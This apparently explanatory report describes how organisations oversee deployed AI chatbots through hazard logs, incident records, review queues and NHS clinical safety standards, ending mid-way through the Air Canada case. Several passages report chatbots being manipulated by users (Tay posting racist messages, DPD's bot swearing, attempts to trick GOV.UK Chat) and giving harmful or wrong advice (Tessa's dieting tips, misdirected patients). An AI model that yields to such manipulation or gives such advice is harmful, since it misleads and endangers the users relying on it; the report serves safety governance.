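# Governing deployed AI chatbots through incident logs, hazard registers and human review

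## How a chatbot in live service is overseen

An AI chatbot uses a large language model, software trained on very large amounts of text, to write plausible replies in ordinary language to almost anything a user types. Organisations usually test a chatbot before release, but problems still turn up in live service, when real users talk to it. Oversight from then on is mostly record-keeping and reading. Staff record possible problems and those that have occurred, and read conversations that users have complained about or that software has flagged as suspicious. They also approve changes before they take effect and track a few safety figures from week to week.

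A hypothetical hospital group runs a chatbot that books appointments and answers health questions. It handles 50,000 conversations a week. At three minutes each, reading them all would take 2,500 hours a week, roughly the full-time work of seventy people. Hardly any hospital would pay for that, so staff will see only a small share of what the chatbot tells patients. Much of designing oversight is choosing which conversations they read.

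### The parts that can change or fail

*Emerging Risks and Mitigations for Public Chatbots* (Stanley and Lettie, 2024), a study for the American research organisation MITRE, stresses that the language model is only one part of a chatbot. GOV.UK Chat, the British government's assistant, illustrates the other parts. According to *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025), the assistant's model comes from the AI company Anthropic, which uses the same model in its own chatbot, Claude.

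The government's engineers have built a database of GOV.UK pages for that model. When someone asks how to apply for a tax reference number, the software searches the database and gives the model the question and the pages it finds. This method, called retrieval-augmented generation, bases answers on documents that somebody has checked. But Stanley and Lettie note that the search becomes less likely to find all the most relevant documents as the database grows, and the model may misstate the ones it receives.

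The service also instructs the model to ignore its training data and use only GOV.UK content, according to *GOV.UK Chat*, a description of the system by DSIT, the department responsible for it. Such standing instructions make up the system prompt, which the operator writes and the software sends along with users' questions. A model usually follows its system prompt but isn't guaranteed to, and a small rewording can change thousands of answers at once.

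Filters check what goes into the model and what comes out. They are needed because some users try to trick chatbots into inappropriate or harmful replies. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports 508 such attempts during two pilots. On the hospital's chatbot, a filter that is too loose lets through a dangerous answer about an overdose, while one that is too strict turns away a parent whose child has just swallowed tablets.

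A stored conversation can cause a chatbot to give a bad answer. GOV.UK Chat, for example, uses a user's earlier messages as context for the next answer, and its help page advises people to clear them before changing the subject so that the answers are more accurate. The stored conversation is also the main evidence a reviewer can later use to work out what happened, and it may contain very private information about a patient.

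### Provider and deployer

Different organisations usually control different parts of a chatbot. The provider develops the AI model or the chatbot product, and the deployer offers the chatbot to its customers, patients or citizens. In the hospital group's case, the hospital is the deployer and the company that rents it a model is the provider. The provider decides what to train the model on, when to change it and when to withdraw it. The hospital writes the system prompt, chooses the documents, sets at least some of the filters and usually keeps the conversation records.

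The legal distinction between deployers and providers is less clear. Under the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 3*, a deployer uses an AI system under its own authority, while a provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that buys a finished chatbot is a deployer, but one that builds its own on a rented model and puts its name on it may well be a provider too. The Act uses the term "downstream provider" for an organisation that builds someone else's model into its own system.

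The split matters most when something goes wrong. If the chatbot gives a wrong answer because of an outdated page, the hospital can remove the page the same day. If the fault lies in the model, the hospital cannot repair it, but can report the fault, put a filter in front of the model or switch to another one.

### Why testing before release is not enough

A language model can answer the same question differently each time, partly because the software picks each next word with some randomness. Answers vary even when engineers turn that randomness off, according to *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a study by the AI company Thinking Machines. Its researchers sent one model the same request 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, which agreed for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words) and then diverged, as *The hidden math bug that makes AI unpredictable* recounts. The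 replies differed because servers process requests in batches whose size varies with traffic, and batch size affects tiny rounding errors that can change which word the model picks. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports significant differences when the batch size changed, and also when only the number or version of the processors changed.

One good test answer is therefore weak evidence about the next answer, and rare faults are easy to miss. Suppose the hospital's chatbot gives a dangerous answer in one conversation out of 2,000. A test of 500 conversations has a 78 per cent chance of containing no dangerous answer (0.9995 to the power of 500). In live service, the same fault produces about 25 dangerous answers a week.

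Test questions also reflect what the testers expected people to ask, so teams have to observe real use. A hospital that tested its chatbot in spring, mostly on appointments, may find in January that half the questions are about flu, or that patients have started pasting in their blood results. The Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) reports that the chatbot's team learned only after a limited release that demand was strongest for tax, driving and transport, and benefits.

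A deployer that changes nothing can still find itself running a different chatbot, because the provider updates or retires the underlying model. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is due to shut down its GPT-5 model for outside developers on 11 December 2026, six months after announcing the date. It promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and at least three months' for specialised variants. Previews may get only about two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. Customers are supposed to use the time to compare the old model with its replacement on representative requests.

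Some changes come without any such interval. In February 2026 OpenAI altered the tone and style of GPT-5.2 Instant, both in ChatGPT and for developers who had built on it. A deployer can also choose the model name "chat-latest", which points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI recommends other models for production, and its *Changelog* lists three changes behind that name between June and October 2026. On 25 September the company fixed a fault in how two of its models read images, and recommended that customers who rely on images rerun their evaluations. If the hospital's patients send in photographs of their prescriptions, the fix changed its service that day without any action by hospital staff.

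### What NIST found about monitoring

In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) study how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The team held three workshops in April and May 2025, one with 33 people from federal agencies, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 participants from NIST's AI Consortium. They also reviewed 87 papers, and sorted statements from the papers and workshops into six categories of monitoring. The right-hand column below applies each category to the hospital's chatbot.

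| Category in Rao and colleagues | What it asks | What the hospital might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Share of sampled answers that match current hospital guidance |
| Operational | Is the service consistently available? | Response times and minutes of downtime |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and of high quality? | Whether patients understand the answers and can check the source |
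| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to talk the chatbot out of its instructions, and how many succeed |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and rules? | Whether staff delete stored conversations on schedule |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether patients put off seeing a doctor after using it |

The report's main finding is that the field agrees monitoring is needed but has not yet agreed on how to do it. The report describes best practices, validated methods and even common terms as "nascent". Participants said it was often unclear what to monitor and what to do once someone had spotted an anomaly. They lacked sets of known correct answers to check a live system against. One participant warned that users ignore pop-up surveys or reply only when they are unhappy. Participants also had not settled who should do the monitoring. The split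 between provider and deployer makes this harder, because a model's developer often does not know how people are using it unless a deployer watches and passes the information on.

This is evidence of what practitioners felt they were missing. The team worked from notes of people's comments and a literature search that stopped in June 2025, and it did not test whether any monitoring method catches more problems than another. Still, the gap seems not to have closed quickly. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST workshop presentation from May 2026, still listed recommendations for responding to AI misuse and malfunction as planned work (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). There is no proven method to copy, so anyone who sets up oversight for a chatbot today has to borrow from older industries and learn from documented failures.

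### Hazard, near miss, incident, control

The vocabulary is borrowed from safety engineering. Suppose the hospital group closes a walk-in clinic and the web team removes the clinic's page from the public site.

A *hazard* is something about the service that could lead to harm, whether or not it has yet. In this case, the hazard is that the chatbot's database can keep a copy of a page after the web team has withdrawn it.

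A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. For example, the chatbot sends a woman with an infected cut to the closed clinic, but she happens to phone first and gets treatment elsewhere in time.

An *incident* is an event in which the service caused or contributed to harm. For example, a man with a similar wound travels to the clinic, finds it locked and goes home. By the time he sees a nurse the next day, the infection has spread.

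A *control* is a measure that makes a hazard less likely or less harmful. For example, a nightly program that deletes withdrawn pages from the database would make a hazard less likely, while a line under every answer telling patients to phone before they travel would make it less harmful. Stanley and Lettie compare controls to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, so the operator stacks several in the hope that the holes do not line up.

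Other bodies use these words differently. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts a near miss as a kind of incident, while *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), an OECD paper, counts it as a hazard. Wei and Heim found no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025, and the law has its own definitions. After the clinic closure, the hospital would report two incidents under Wei and Heim's definition and one under the OECD's, so incident counts from different organisations mean little unless the reader knows which definition each one used.

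### One wrong answer and five instruments

Five instruments turn this vocabulary into routine work:

- The hazard register is the maintained list of known hazards, with the causes, controls and owner of each, and a score for how likely and how severe the harm is.
- An incident record is the structured account of one incident or near miss, from detection to correction.
- The review queue is the ordered list of user reports and flags waiting for a human decision. A flag is an automated mark on a conversation that may need attention.
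- Sign-off is a named person's or group's recorded approval that a release or change may go live.
- Indicators are figures that staff track over time to see whether the service is safe and whether their oversight of it works.

The wrong answer about the clinic would pass through all of them. Nine days after the clinic closes, the woman with the infected cut presses the "report" button and writes that it has shut. Her report enters the review queue, and the next morning a reviewer opens the conversation, confirms the mistake and sees which page the chatbot had retrieved.

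The reviewer starts an incident record that lists what the chatbot told the user, the versions of the model and system prompt, the page, the time, and the outcome, which was a near miss. The reviewer also has to find out how far the problem extends, and searches the stored conversations for the same page. The search finds fourteen more users whom the chatbot sent to the clinic. Staff contact those they can reach, find the man whose infection spread, and open a second record for him, classified as an incident rather than a near miss.

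Both records go to the owner of the matching entry in the hazard register. The entry rates outdated information as unlikely and lists one control, an email from the web team whenever a page changes. Nobody sent the email, so the owner raises the likelihood and proposes the nightly deletion program instead.

That program is itself a change to the live service, so it needs sign-off. It also creates a new hazard: if the public website went down one night, the program might treat every page as deleted and empty the database. The hospital's clinical safety lead asks the engineers to make it stop and alert someone if more than fifty pages vanish at once. Before the safety lead signs off, the engineers put the clinic question to the revised chatbot 200 times, because one correct answer would prove little. They also keep the old version ready in case they need to return to it, which is called a rollback.

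The episode gave the hospital two indicators to track. One is the number of answers that draw on withdrawn pages, which had been fifteen in roughly 64,000 conversations and should now be zero. The other is the time from the first wrong answer to the correction, which was well over a week. Only one of the fifteen users had reported anything, so the hospital cannot take a lack of reports as evidence that the chatbot is answering correctly. The software now flags any answer that draws on a withdrawn page, and the conversation goes into the review queue whether or not the patient complains.

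## Hazard registers, from hospital software to chatbots (2009–2026)

Hospitals took the hazard register from aviation and other high-risk industries, where engineers use it to argue in writing that a system is safe enough to run. National reviews urged health services to adapt the practice because faults in hospital software can also harm patients. *Health informatics* (2008), a technical report from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), gave guidance to hospitals that install such software, and England introduced two standards of its own in 2009.

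The standards are now called DCB0129, for organisations that make health software, and DCB0160, for those that deploy it. The current versions date from 2018, four years before ChatGPT. According to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, health organisations and manufacturers have trained and appointed thousands of safety officers under the standards. No other published scheme for software seems as fully worked out, so this is the obvious one to borrow for a chatbot.

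NHS bodies must "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than complying with them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind care organisations and software suppliers. In practice, suppliers already have little choice, because the NHS warns developers that hospitals will not be able to use a product that fails DCB0129.

### The safety officer, the workshop and the safety case

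Both standards require a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration and training in clinical risk. An NHS England guide for general practices lists tasks the officer may do or oversee: holding hazard workshops, judging the evidence that staff have reduced or accepted each risk, and writing or reviewing the documents.

Tees, Esk and Wear Valleys NHS Foundation Trust's *Clinical Risk Management Procedure* (2023) sets out the whole routine used at one trust in northern England. Staff ask five questions about any new system, and a single yes brings it under DCB0160. One question is whether the system influences how patients gain access to services, as a chatbot that books appointments does. Another is whether wrong information could mislead a healthcare professional. None of the questions covers whether it could mislead the patient directly, presumably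 because clinicians were the main readers of hospital software when the standards were developed.

The officer then arranges a hazard workshop, where the manufacturer demonstrates the system and clinicians, IT staff, information governance staff, the project team and patients or carers look for what could go wrong. The trust uses the Structured What-If Technique, in which participants break a process into single tasks and test each one against a list of guidewords. For the hospital group's chatbot, the tasks might be reading the patient's message, finding a page, answering and offering an appointment, and the guidewords might include "missing", "late" and "wrong". Applying "wrong" to "offering an appointment" leads participants to ask what happens if the chatbot offers a routine appointment to a person who needs an ambulance.

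The results go into the hazard log, as the hazard register is called in Britain. The officer then writes a safety case report, using the log to argue that the system is safe for release. The report identifies the exact product and configuration, the remaining risks and how staff checked the main controls. Before release, reviewers consider whether the team has found all foreseeable hazards, whether evidence supports the controls, and whether there is a plan for monitoring the live service. The officer and the trust's chief clinical information officer approve the documents, and the officer recommends whether the project can proceed.

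The manufacturer and the hospital each keep a hazard log. The trust asks for the supplier's log and safety case as soon as possible after signing a contract, and builds on them. This works less well for a rented language model. Under the trust's procedure, the model would count as a third-party component, and according to the procedure, the original suppliers of such components are unlikely to have assessed them for health use. The hospital would then have to assess the model, knowing much less about it than the AI company does.

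### One row of the log

Suppose the workshop concludes that the hospital's chatbot could tell a patient with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment. Staff score the hazard by choosing a severity and a likelihood and reading the result off a matrix. The trust reproduces this one as the clinical safety standards' own:

| Severity | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
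|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

A score of 4 or 5 is unacceptable, and staff must remove the hazard or add controls. A 3 is undesirable but acceptable if further reduction is impractical. A 2 is acceptable if the cost of reducing the risk further outweighs the benefit, and a 1 needs no action.

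Severity depends on the injury and on how many patients suffer it. Inconvenience to a single patient is Minor, one death is Major, and several deaths are Catastrophic. Likelihood is defined in words, with "Very high" meaning certain or almost certain, "Medium" meaning possible, and "Very low" meaning a negligible or nearly negligible possibility. The NHS's *111 Referral Standard*, the safety case for referrals from the 111 phone line, has the same definitions.

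The finished row for the chatbot might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The chatbot tells a patient with chest pain to wait for a routine appointment |
| Cause | The patient describes the pain in unusual words, or mentions it in passing while booking, and the model treats the message as a booking request |
| Effect | A heart attack goes untreated, and the patient dies or suffers permanent damage |
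| Existing controls | A notice on the booking page tells people with chest pain to call 999; clerks look through new bookings on the next working day |
| Severity | Major |
| Initial likelihood and score | High, 4 |
| Added controls | A filter looks for chest pain and related symptoms, replaces the chatbot's answer with an instruction to call 999 and blocks the booking; anyone who mentions another new symptom gets the number of the nurse advice line instead of a routine slot |
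| Residual likelihood and score | Low, 3 |
| Owner | Lead nurse for urgent care |
| Evidence | Dated results of 300 test messages in patients' own words, with the versions of the model, system prompt and filter; a test showing that the booking function refuses a slot once the filter has acted |
| What reopens the row | A report that a patient with chest pain got a routine slot; any change to the model, system prompt or filter; a serious incident; otherwise a yearly review |

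The trust tells its staff to judge severity by what would typically happen, because almost any fault in health software could lead to a death in extraordinary circumstances. An untreated heart attack can kill in ordinary circumstances, so the team records the severity as Major.

The initial likelihood counts only safeguards that the care setting normally has. Patients may not read the notice, and the clerks may look at the booking two days too late. The team rates the likelihood High, which makes the score 4, so the chatbot cannot go live without further controls.

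With the filter and the nurse line in place, the team lowers the likelihood to Low and the score to 3. An engineer argues for Very low, and therefore a 2, because the filter caught all 300 test messages. The safety officer refuses because a filter that missed one message in a hundred would have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all 300 (0.99 to the power of 300). If 200 patients a week mention chest pain, such a filter would miss about two of them.

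Because the residual score is 3, the officer must explain why reducing the risk further is impractical. Nurses could still check every answer before the patient sees it, but that would take about seventy full-time staff, so the officer records this and recommends release. The officer also adds a row to the register because the trust's procedure requires staff to check whether a control creates new hazards. This filter could send people with pulled muscles to the emergency department, or stop heart patients from booking their check-ups.

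If the hazard entry had read only "chatbot gives wrong answer", it would have been too vague for anyone to choose a severity, name a control or write a test. In a thesis on NHS safety practice, White developed a framework for writing meaningful hazard descriptions and tried it out with clinical safety officers. They found it practical enough that NHS Digital began building it into training.

Even trained users disagree about two of the columns. Safehand's *Review of the DCB 0129 0160 standards part 6*, which the consultancy published during NHS England's 2026 consultation, reports as a problem that organisations fill in "existing controls" and "initial clinical risk" in very different ways. The official guidance describes existing controls as measures "currently in place". The chest-pain filter fits that description once it is running, so at the next yearly review somebody could move it into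 that column and cut the initial score from 4 to 3. The scores would then no longer show how much the hospital depends on the filter. Safehand treats as existing controls only safeguards in the clinical environment, such as training and common procedures, and puts everything else under added controls, and the trust does much the same.

### Faults in the scoring

The matrix gives some very different hazards the same score. A possible patient death (Medium and Major) and an almost certain inconvenience to one patient (Very high and Minor) both score 3. A hospital with twenty hazards scored 3 can't tell from the scores which to tackle first.

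The scoring can also hide an improvement. Suppose the hospital had rated the chest-pain hazard Medium and then installed a filter that brought it down to Low. The score would have been 3 both before and after, although the filter might have prevented most of the deaths. A manager who looked only at scores would see no reason to pay for the filter.

Splitting a hazard can lower its score without making anyone safer. The hospital's original row scores 4 because its likelihood is High and its severity is Major. Someone could replace it with five rows, for tightness, pain in the arm, pain in the jaw, breathlessness and a feeling like indigestion. Each is less likely than the original hazard, so each might rate only Medium for likelihood and score 3. The hospital might then be allowed to accept a risk that it previously had to control.

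A deeper problem with likelihood is that the definitions do not specify a period of time or a number of uses. If 200 patients a week tell the chatbot about chest pain, one in twenty of them is having an emergency, and the chatbot tells 5 per cent of those to wait, it misdirects 26 patients a year. If one in ten of those dies or suffers permanent damage, that makes 2.6 patients a year, out of 2.6 million conversations. The chance per conversation is one in a million, which sounds like Very low and gives a score of 2. The chance per year is almost certain, which is Very high and gives a score of 5. The hazard is therefore acceptable or unacceptable depending on which measure the assessor uses, and the form does not require the assessor to specify one.

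Most of those fractions are guesses, and a real hospital would struggle to improve on them, but the 5 per cent has some basis in research. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), doctors assessed 888 answers that four chatbots gave to 222 questions from patients. They judged 5 per cent of the answers from Anthropic's Claude unsafe, and 13 per cent of those from OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama. Using 13 per cent instead raises the estimate to almost seven patients harmed a year. But newer models have replaced those four, the questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and none of the chatbots had this hospital's documents, filters or patients. The hospital therefore can't take its own rate from the study, but the study is a reason not to write "Very low" without evidence.

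The number of patients affected causes a similar problem. The severity scale distinguishes one death from several, which suits a fault in one patient's record, but a single edit to the system prompt can make a chatbot give the same bad advice to everyone who asks. If the team expects that, the chest-pain hazard becomes Catastrophic, and its residual score rises from 3 to 4. The trust's procedure would then require the hospital to look for further controls. If the hospital could not get the score below 4, it could release the chatbot only if the clinical benefits justified the risk.

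The matrix can reasonably be defended because its main purpose is to force a decision, and a coarse scale may be enough for that. In the example, a score of 4 stopped a release, and a score of 3 meant the officer had to justify one in writing. A more exact method would need rates that nobody has before launch, and false precision could mislead people more than a rating of "possible" does. Staff are also not supposed to read the scores in isolation. The trust combines the residual risks into an overall profile, and the safety case describes the most notable hazards in words, which should reveal when somebody has split one hazard into five.

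That defence applies better to stopping a bad release than to ranking hazards or showing whether controls work. For the last two purposes, the hospital should write a number beside each likelihood, with its denominator and source, even if the source is a guess by two nurses. Rates measured in live conversations can replace the guess later.

### What language models strain

A workshop can go through every field of a booking form, but not everything a patient might type into a chatbot. Participants may well think of "chest pain" but not of "elephant sitting on me". Guidewords help them imagine how a task could fail, but the task keeps changing because patients will use a chatbot for things that nobody designed it to do. The trust's procedure also allows staff to consider leaving out functions that would be harmful only in malicious use. That may be sensible for an internal records system. The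 public made hundreds of attempts to trick GOV.UK Chat during its pilots, so the hazard register for a public chatbot should also cover manipulation.

Makers of AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the clinical notes, face the same problem. TORTUS AI tested its scribe in a programme run by the MHRA, Britain's medicines regulator, and reported the results in the regulator's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026). The company found that a scribe can unintentionally do things outside its intended purpose, and that there is no established way to detect this. Detection depends largely on the clinicians who must review each note. When a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain, no clinician checks the answer before the patient reads it.

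TORTUS also measured the effect of a control that looks for invented content in draft notes and removes it. The control cut the share of text with such content from 2.2 to 0.3 per cent in simulated consultations, a reduction of 86 per cent, and from 2.9 to 1.3 per cent in real ones, a reduction of 55 per cent. A second control, meant to block instructions that conflict with the scribe's purpose, worked in simulations full of planted instructions but made little difference in real use, probably because clinicians rarely give such instructions. These are the company's figures for its own product, but they suggest that a residual score based on tests before release will often be too low, and that the owner of a row should score it again after a few weeks of live service.

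Model updates can also make the row out of date. The trust expects the manufacturer to announce a planned change, after which the technical owner tests it and talks to the safety officer. But an AI company may change a model without changing its name, and with little or no notice. The 300 chest-pain tests were then run on a model no longer in use, and nobody reopens the row because nobody at the hospital knows about the change. Gigiu (2025), in *Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety*, attributes this gap to the standards, which were written for software that gives the same output for the same input and do not define what evidence of model drift belongs in a hazard log. Gigiu proposes filling the gap with techniques that explain a model's outputs, but illustrates the idea only with a simulated early-warning system for sepsis.

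It would take less work for the hospital to send the 300 messages to the live chatbot every night and reopen the row if the filter misses one or the answers change noticeably. Release sign-off covers approval of the updates themselves.

Another method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats changes to the model as a source of hazards from the start. It examines the actions by which people and software control a system. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applies STPA to a product built on language models, and the actions it covers include modifying a model. Analysts ask what would happen if an action were absent, incorrect, mistimed, out of sequence, prolonged or stopped early. The hospital could ask this about a temporary filter that it installs while the AI company repairs a fault. If engineers remove the filter before the repair has reached every server,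 some patients will get the old answers unfiltered. A What-If workshop organised around the patient's booking could easily miss this hazard. The paper found language models useful for working through the checklist, though people still had to decide which controls to change.

### A hazard log for a real hospital agent

With public examples, each hospital would not have to write a hazard log from scratch. NHS Digital published a generic log for online and video consultation tools, though it describes the entries as for reference only and not definitive. The *UK Core Hazard Log* is also public and covers a data standard. It is revised over time, and the clinical safety officer has to approve each version.

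*Safety Assurance for Patient-Facing Clinical Conversational Agents (CAs)* (Aftab, 2025), a University of York doctoral thesis, covers a system closer to a chatbot. It presents a hazard log and a safety case for Hinata, a conversational agent used in NHS hospitals. Aftab traces data through the system, from the patient's call and speech-to-text conversion to the selection of the agent's next action and a supervisor's input. For each data flow, Aftab uses guidewords to find possible deviations, identifies the hazards they could cause, and derives safety requirements for the system, the machine-learning model and the data behind the model.

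The thesis also analyses an agent for women with diabetes in pregnancy. Its safety argument treats giving an incorrect insulin dose and giving no dose as separate hazards. A team that checked only whether the agent's answers were correct might overlook cases where it gave no answer. The hazard register for the hospital's chatbot likewise needs one row for incorrect emergency advice and another for no emergency advice.

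Hinata is an easier case than a chatbot built on a large language model. It classifies what a patient says by intent, so an analyst can ask what happens if it picks the wrong intent. The method of following data from one part to the next should carry over to the hospital's chatbot, with rows for the document search, the system prompt, the model and the filters, but the analyst can't list every wrong answer because the model's replies are open-ended.

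Aftab also scores severity differently from the trust, using the worst plausible outcome rather than a typical one. If a chatbot sends someone with an infected cut to a closed clinic, the typical outcome is a wasted trip and the worst plausible one is sepsis. One organisation could rate the same event Minor and the other Major, so readers cannot compare their scores unless each states its rule.

Research on language models offers safety officers limited help with failures. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models*, a review of research on a related use, found that only six of its studies (20 per cent) analysed how the models failed and only one examined the risks to patients.

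### Paperwork and working controls

A complete log can list controls that do not work, such as the email the web team never sent when the walk-in clinic closed.

The trust's procedure guards against this by requiring staff to trace each control to evidence before release. That evidence may consist of configuration decisions, test scripts, training materials or operating procedures. But an operating procedure shows only that someone wrote an instruction, and a hospital could have filed one for the clinic email in good faith. The trust also accepts that statements of fact about a product's design or intended use may need no formal evidence. It might therefore accept "The chatbot is not intended for emergencies" without evidence, although that statement would not stop patients from typing in their symptoms.

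The approvals are only partly independent. The safety officer writes the hazard log and the safety case, and is also one of the two people who approve them. The other approver, the chief clinical information officer, is part of top management, as the procedure defines it. Other groups discuss and ratify the documents, but an independent audit takes place only if top management requests one. If a safety officer were under pressure to meet a launch date, few people would be in a position to object to the officer's decisions, though nothing here suggests that the trust's officers do their work badly.

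Supporters of the method can point to the checks that follow an incident. At this trust, the safety officer must then check whether the log missed a hazard or cause, whether the level of risk has changed, and whether a control works less well than people had assumed. The officer and the chief clinical information officer also review the list of safety incidents at least once a month. If they do this seriously, they can find out from live service where the log's predictions were wrong. The clinic email would have failed that check after the first misdirected patient. Without a log, nobody would have been named as responsible for raising the likelihood rating or proposing a better control.

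There is little evidence that this prevents harm. Stakeholders whom Aftab interviewed valued the safety case for governance, trust and communication, and the interviews suggested that the method helps identify failures that depend on context. They did not show that patients came to less harm. Until somebody measures that, a hospital can at least require a dated observation of the control working in the evidence column. For the chest-pain filter, that means last night's test results and a sample of real conversations in which the filter activated.

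### NHS England's review of the standards

NHS England has so far extended its existing method to AI. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, now in its second version, tells hospitals to appoint a clinical safety officer and prepare a hazard log, a safety case and a monitoring framework for a scribe, as they would for other software. It warns that language models may introduce new functions unintentionally, and that users can unintentionally push a product beyond its purpose. One of its examples is a scribe that mistakes a patient's hypothetical remark for a confirmed diagnosis. Pilots may last up to four months, and suppliers must still follow the rules during them.

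The guidance is firmer about live service than the scoring matrix suggests. Hospitals should collect and analyse their own monitoring data, independently of the manufacturer, and compare the performance they observe with what the supplier reports. That suits the hospital's chatbot well, but the guidance also relies on trained staff to approve each output before anyone acts on it. A chatbot that answers patients directly needs a different control in place of that approval.

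Between January and July 2025, NHS England held 11 focus groups on the two standards with manufacturers, care providers, safety officers and industry experts. All the groups supported mandatory requirements and concluded that no existing standard could replace these two. They also all found serious gaps, including in the governance of AI. They said that monitoring after release needed strengthening and that current ways of checking compliance were insufficient. Many participants work with the standards for a living, which makes their support weak evidence that the standards work but gives their criticisms more weight.

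A public consultation followed, closing on 11 September 2026. NHS England put 41 questions, including whether low-risk products should face fewer requirements, whether the standards should accommodate software developed in short cycles, and whether people who are not registered clinicians should be able to become safety officers. Only one question was directly about extending the rules to AI, and it concerned the implementation guidance. It was in the optional third part of the questionnaire, but NHS England expected to base changes to the binding specifications on answers to the second part. Respondents could still propose new AI requirements in the second part, in a box for anything missing. NHS England has promised to publish a summary of the responses and its proposed approach to revising the standards. For now, a hospital with a chatbot has to write its own rules for uncertain likelihoods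 and unannounced model updates.

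## Incident records and the first public chatbot failures (2016–2024)

An incident record shows where a prediction in the hazard register turned out to be wrong in live service. Aviation and health care collected such records long before public chatbots existed, and much of what they learned about getting people to report incidents also applies to chatbots.

### Lessons from pilots and nurses

Pilots in the United States can report their own mistakes to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run since 1976. Unlike the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), NASA can't fine pilots or suspend their licences, and its analysts remove identifying details before they share a report. A pilot who files within ten days usually avoids the FAA's penalty for an unintentional violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

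This arrangement brings in reports of near misses that people outside the cockpit might otherwise never hear about. Near misses are much more common than accidents and often have the same causes, so an organisation can learn from them before anyone gets hurt. In the hospital group's closed-clinic case, a near-miss report led staff to the man whose infection had spread.

The hospital needs to protect its own staff in a similar way. If it disciplines the web editor who forgot to send the email about the clinic, the next editor who forgets will have good reason to correct the page without telling anyone.

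Blaming the editor would also end the investigation before it reached causes that a reprimand would not fix. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a scheme from aviation that sorts causes into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that preceded them, supervision, and the organisation as a whole. At the hospital, the unsafe act was forgetting the email. Perhaps the editor had no checklist for removing a page, and no manager checked that such emails went out. Above all, the hospital had launched a public chatbot whose only safeguard against outdated pages was one person's memory.

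Hospitals' experience also shows why the number of reports is a poor measure of harm. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had captured only about 14 per cent of the events that harmed Medicare patients. If a hospital with 100 such events a year persuaded its staff to report twice as often, its count would rise from 14 to 28 with no change in harm. A manager who treated the rise as a failure would teach staff to stop reporting. Similarly, a larger "report" button on a chatbot will probably bring in more complaints about the same answers.

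### Tay, Tessa and DPD

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Tay learned partly from the people who wrote to it, and within a day users had got it to post racist and antisemitic messages. The posts were public, so anyone could see the fault as it happened. Microsoft took Tay offline and apologised in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), attributing the posts to a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability. Lee noted in *Tay*, for the BBC, that the company did not explain precisely what the vulnerability was.

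On 30 March Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter while testing it, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Tay posted about drugs, and the company shut it down again. Switching the chatbot off had stopped the first incident, but evidently no control prevented a tester from switching it back on.

Tessa was a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. Fortune (2023) reported that the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, planned to replace its helpline's human staff with Tessa on 1 June 2023. On 29 May the activist Sharon Maxwell posted on Instagram that Tessa had given her dieting tips. According to Global News' *Eating disorder AI chatbot disabled after giving out weight-loss advice*, these included counting calories and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer a day, which is dangerous advice for many people with an eating disorder.

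The charity's vice-president for communications first commented that the post was "a flat out lie" and then asked Maxwell for screenshots, the Daily Dot reported. The charity took Tessa offline the day after the post, according to The Washington Times (2023). A less determined user might have given up after the first response.

The charity's account of the cause was confused. In TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice*, its chief executive blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, and said that the arrangement with the supplier did not allow generated text. Michigan Public (2023) reported that researchers had designed Tessa and that AI capabilities added later caused the harmful advice. If that is right, the charity did not know what kind of software it was running. Better filters might help if tricking was the cause, but a charity that misses a supplier's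 upgrade needs a way to check which version it is using.

The delivery company DPD had a less serious failure in January 2024. Ashley Beauchamp, a customer in Britain, could not get useful help from the company's chatbot in tracing a missing parcel. Beauchamp then got the chatbot to swear and to write a poem about how bad DPD was, and posted screenshots on X, where they spread widely. DPD attributed the behaviour to an error after a system update and disabled the AI part of the chat. The company has not published what the update changed or how it tested the update.

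### Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's policy page, which ruled out claims after travel.

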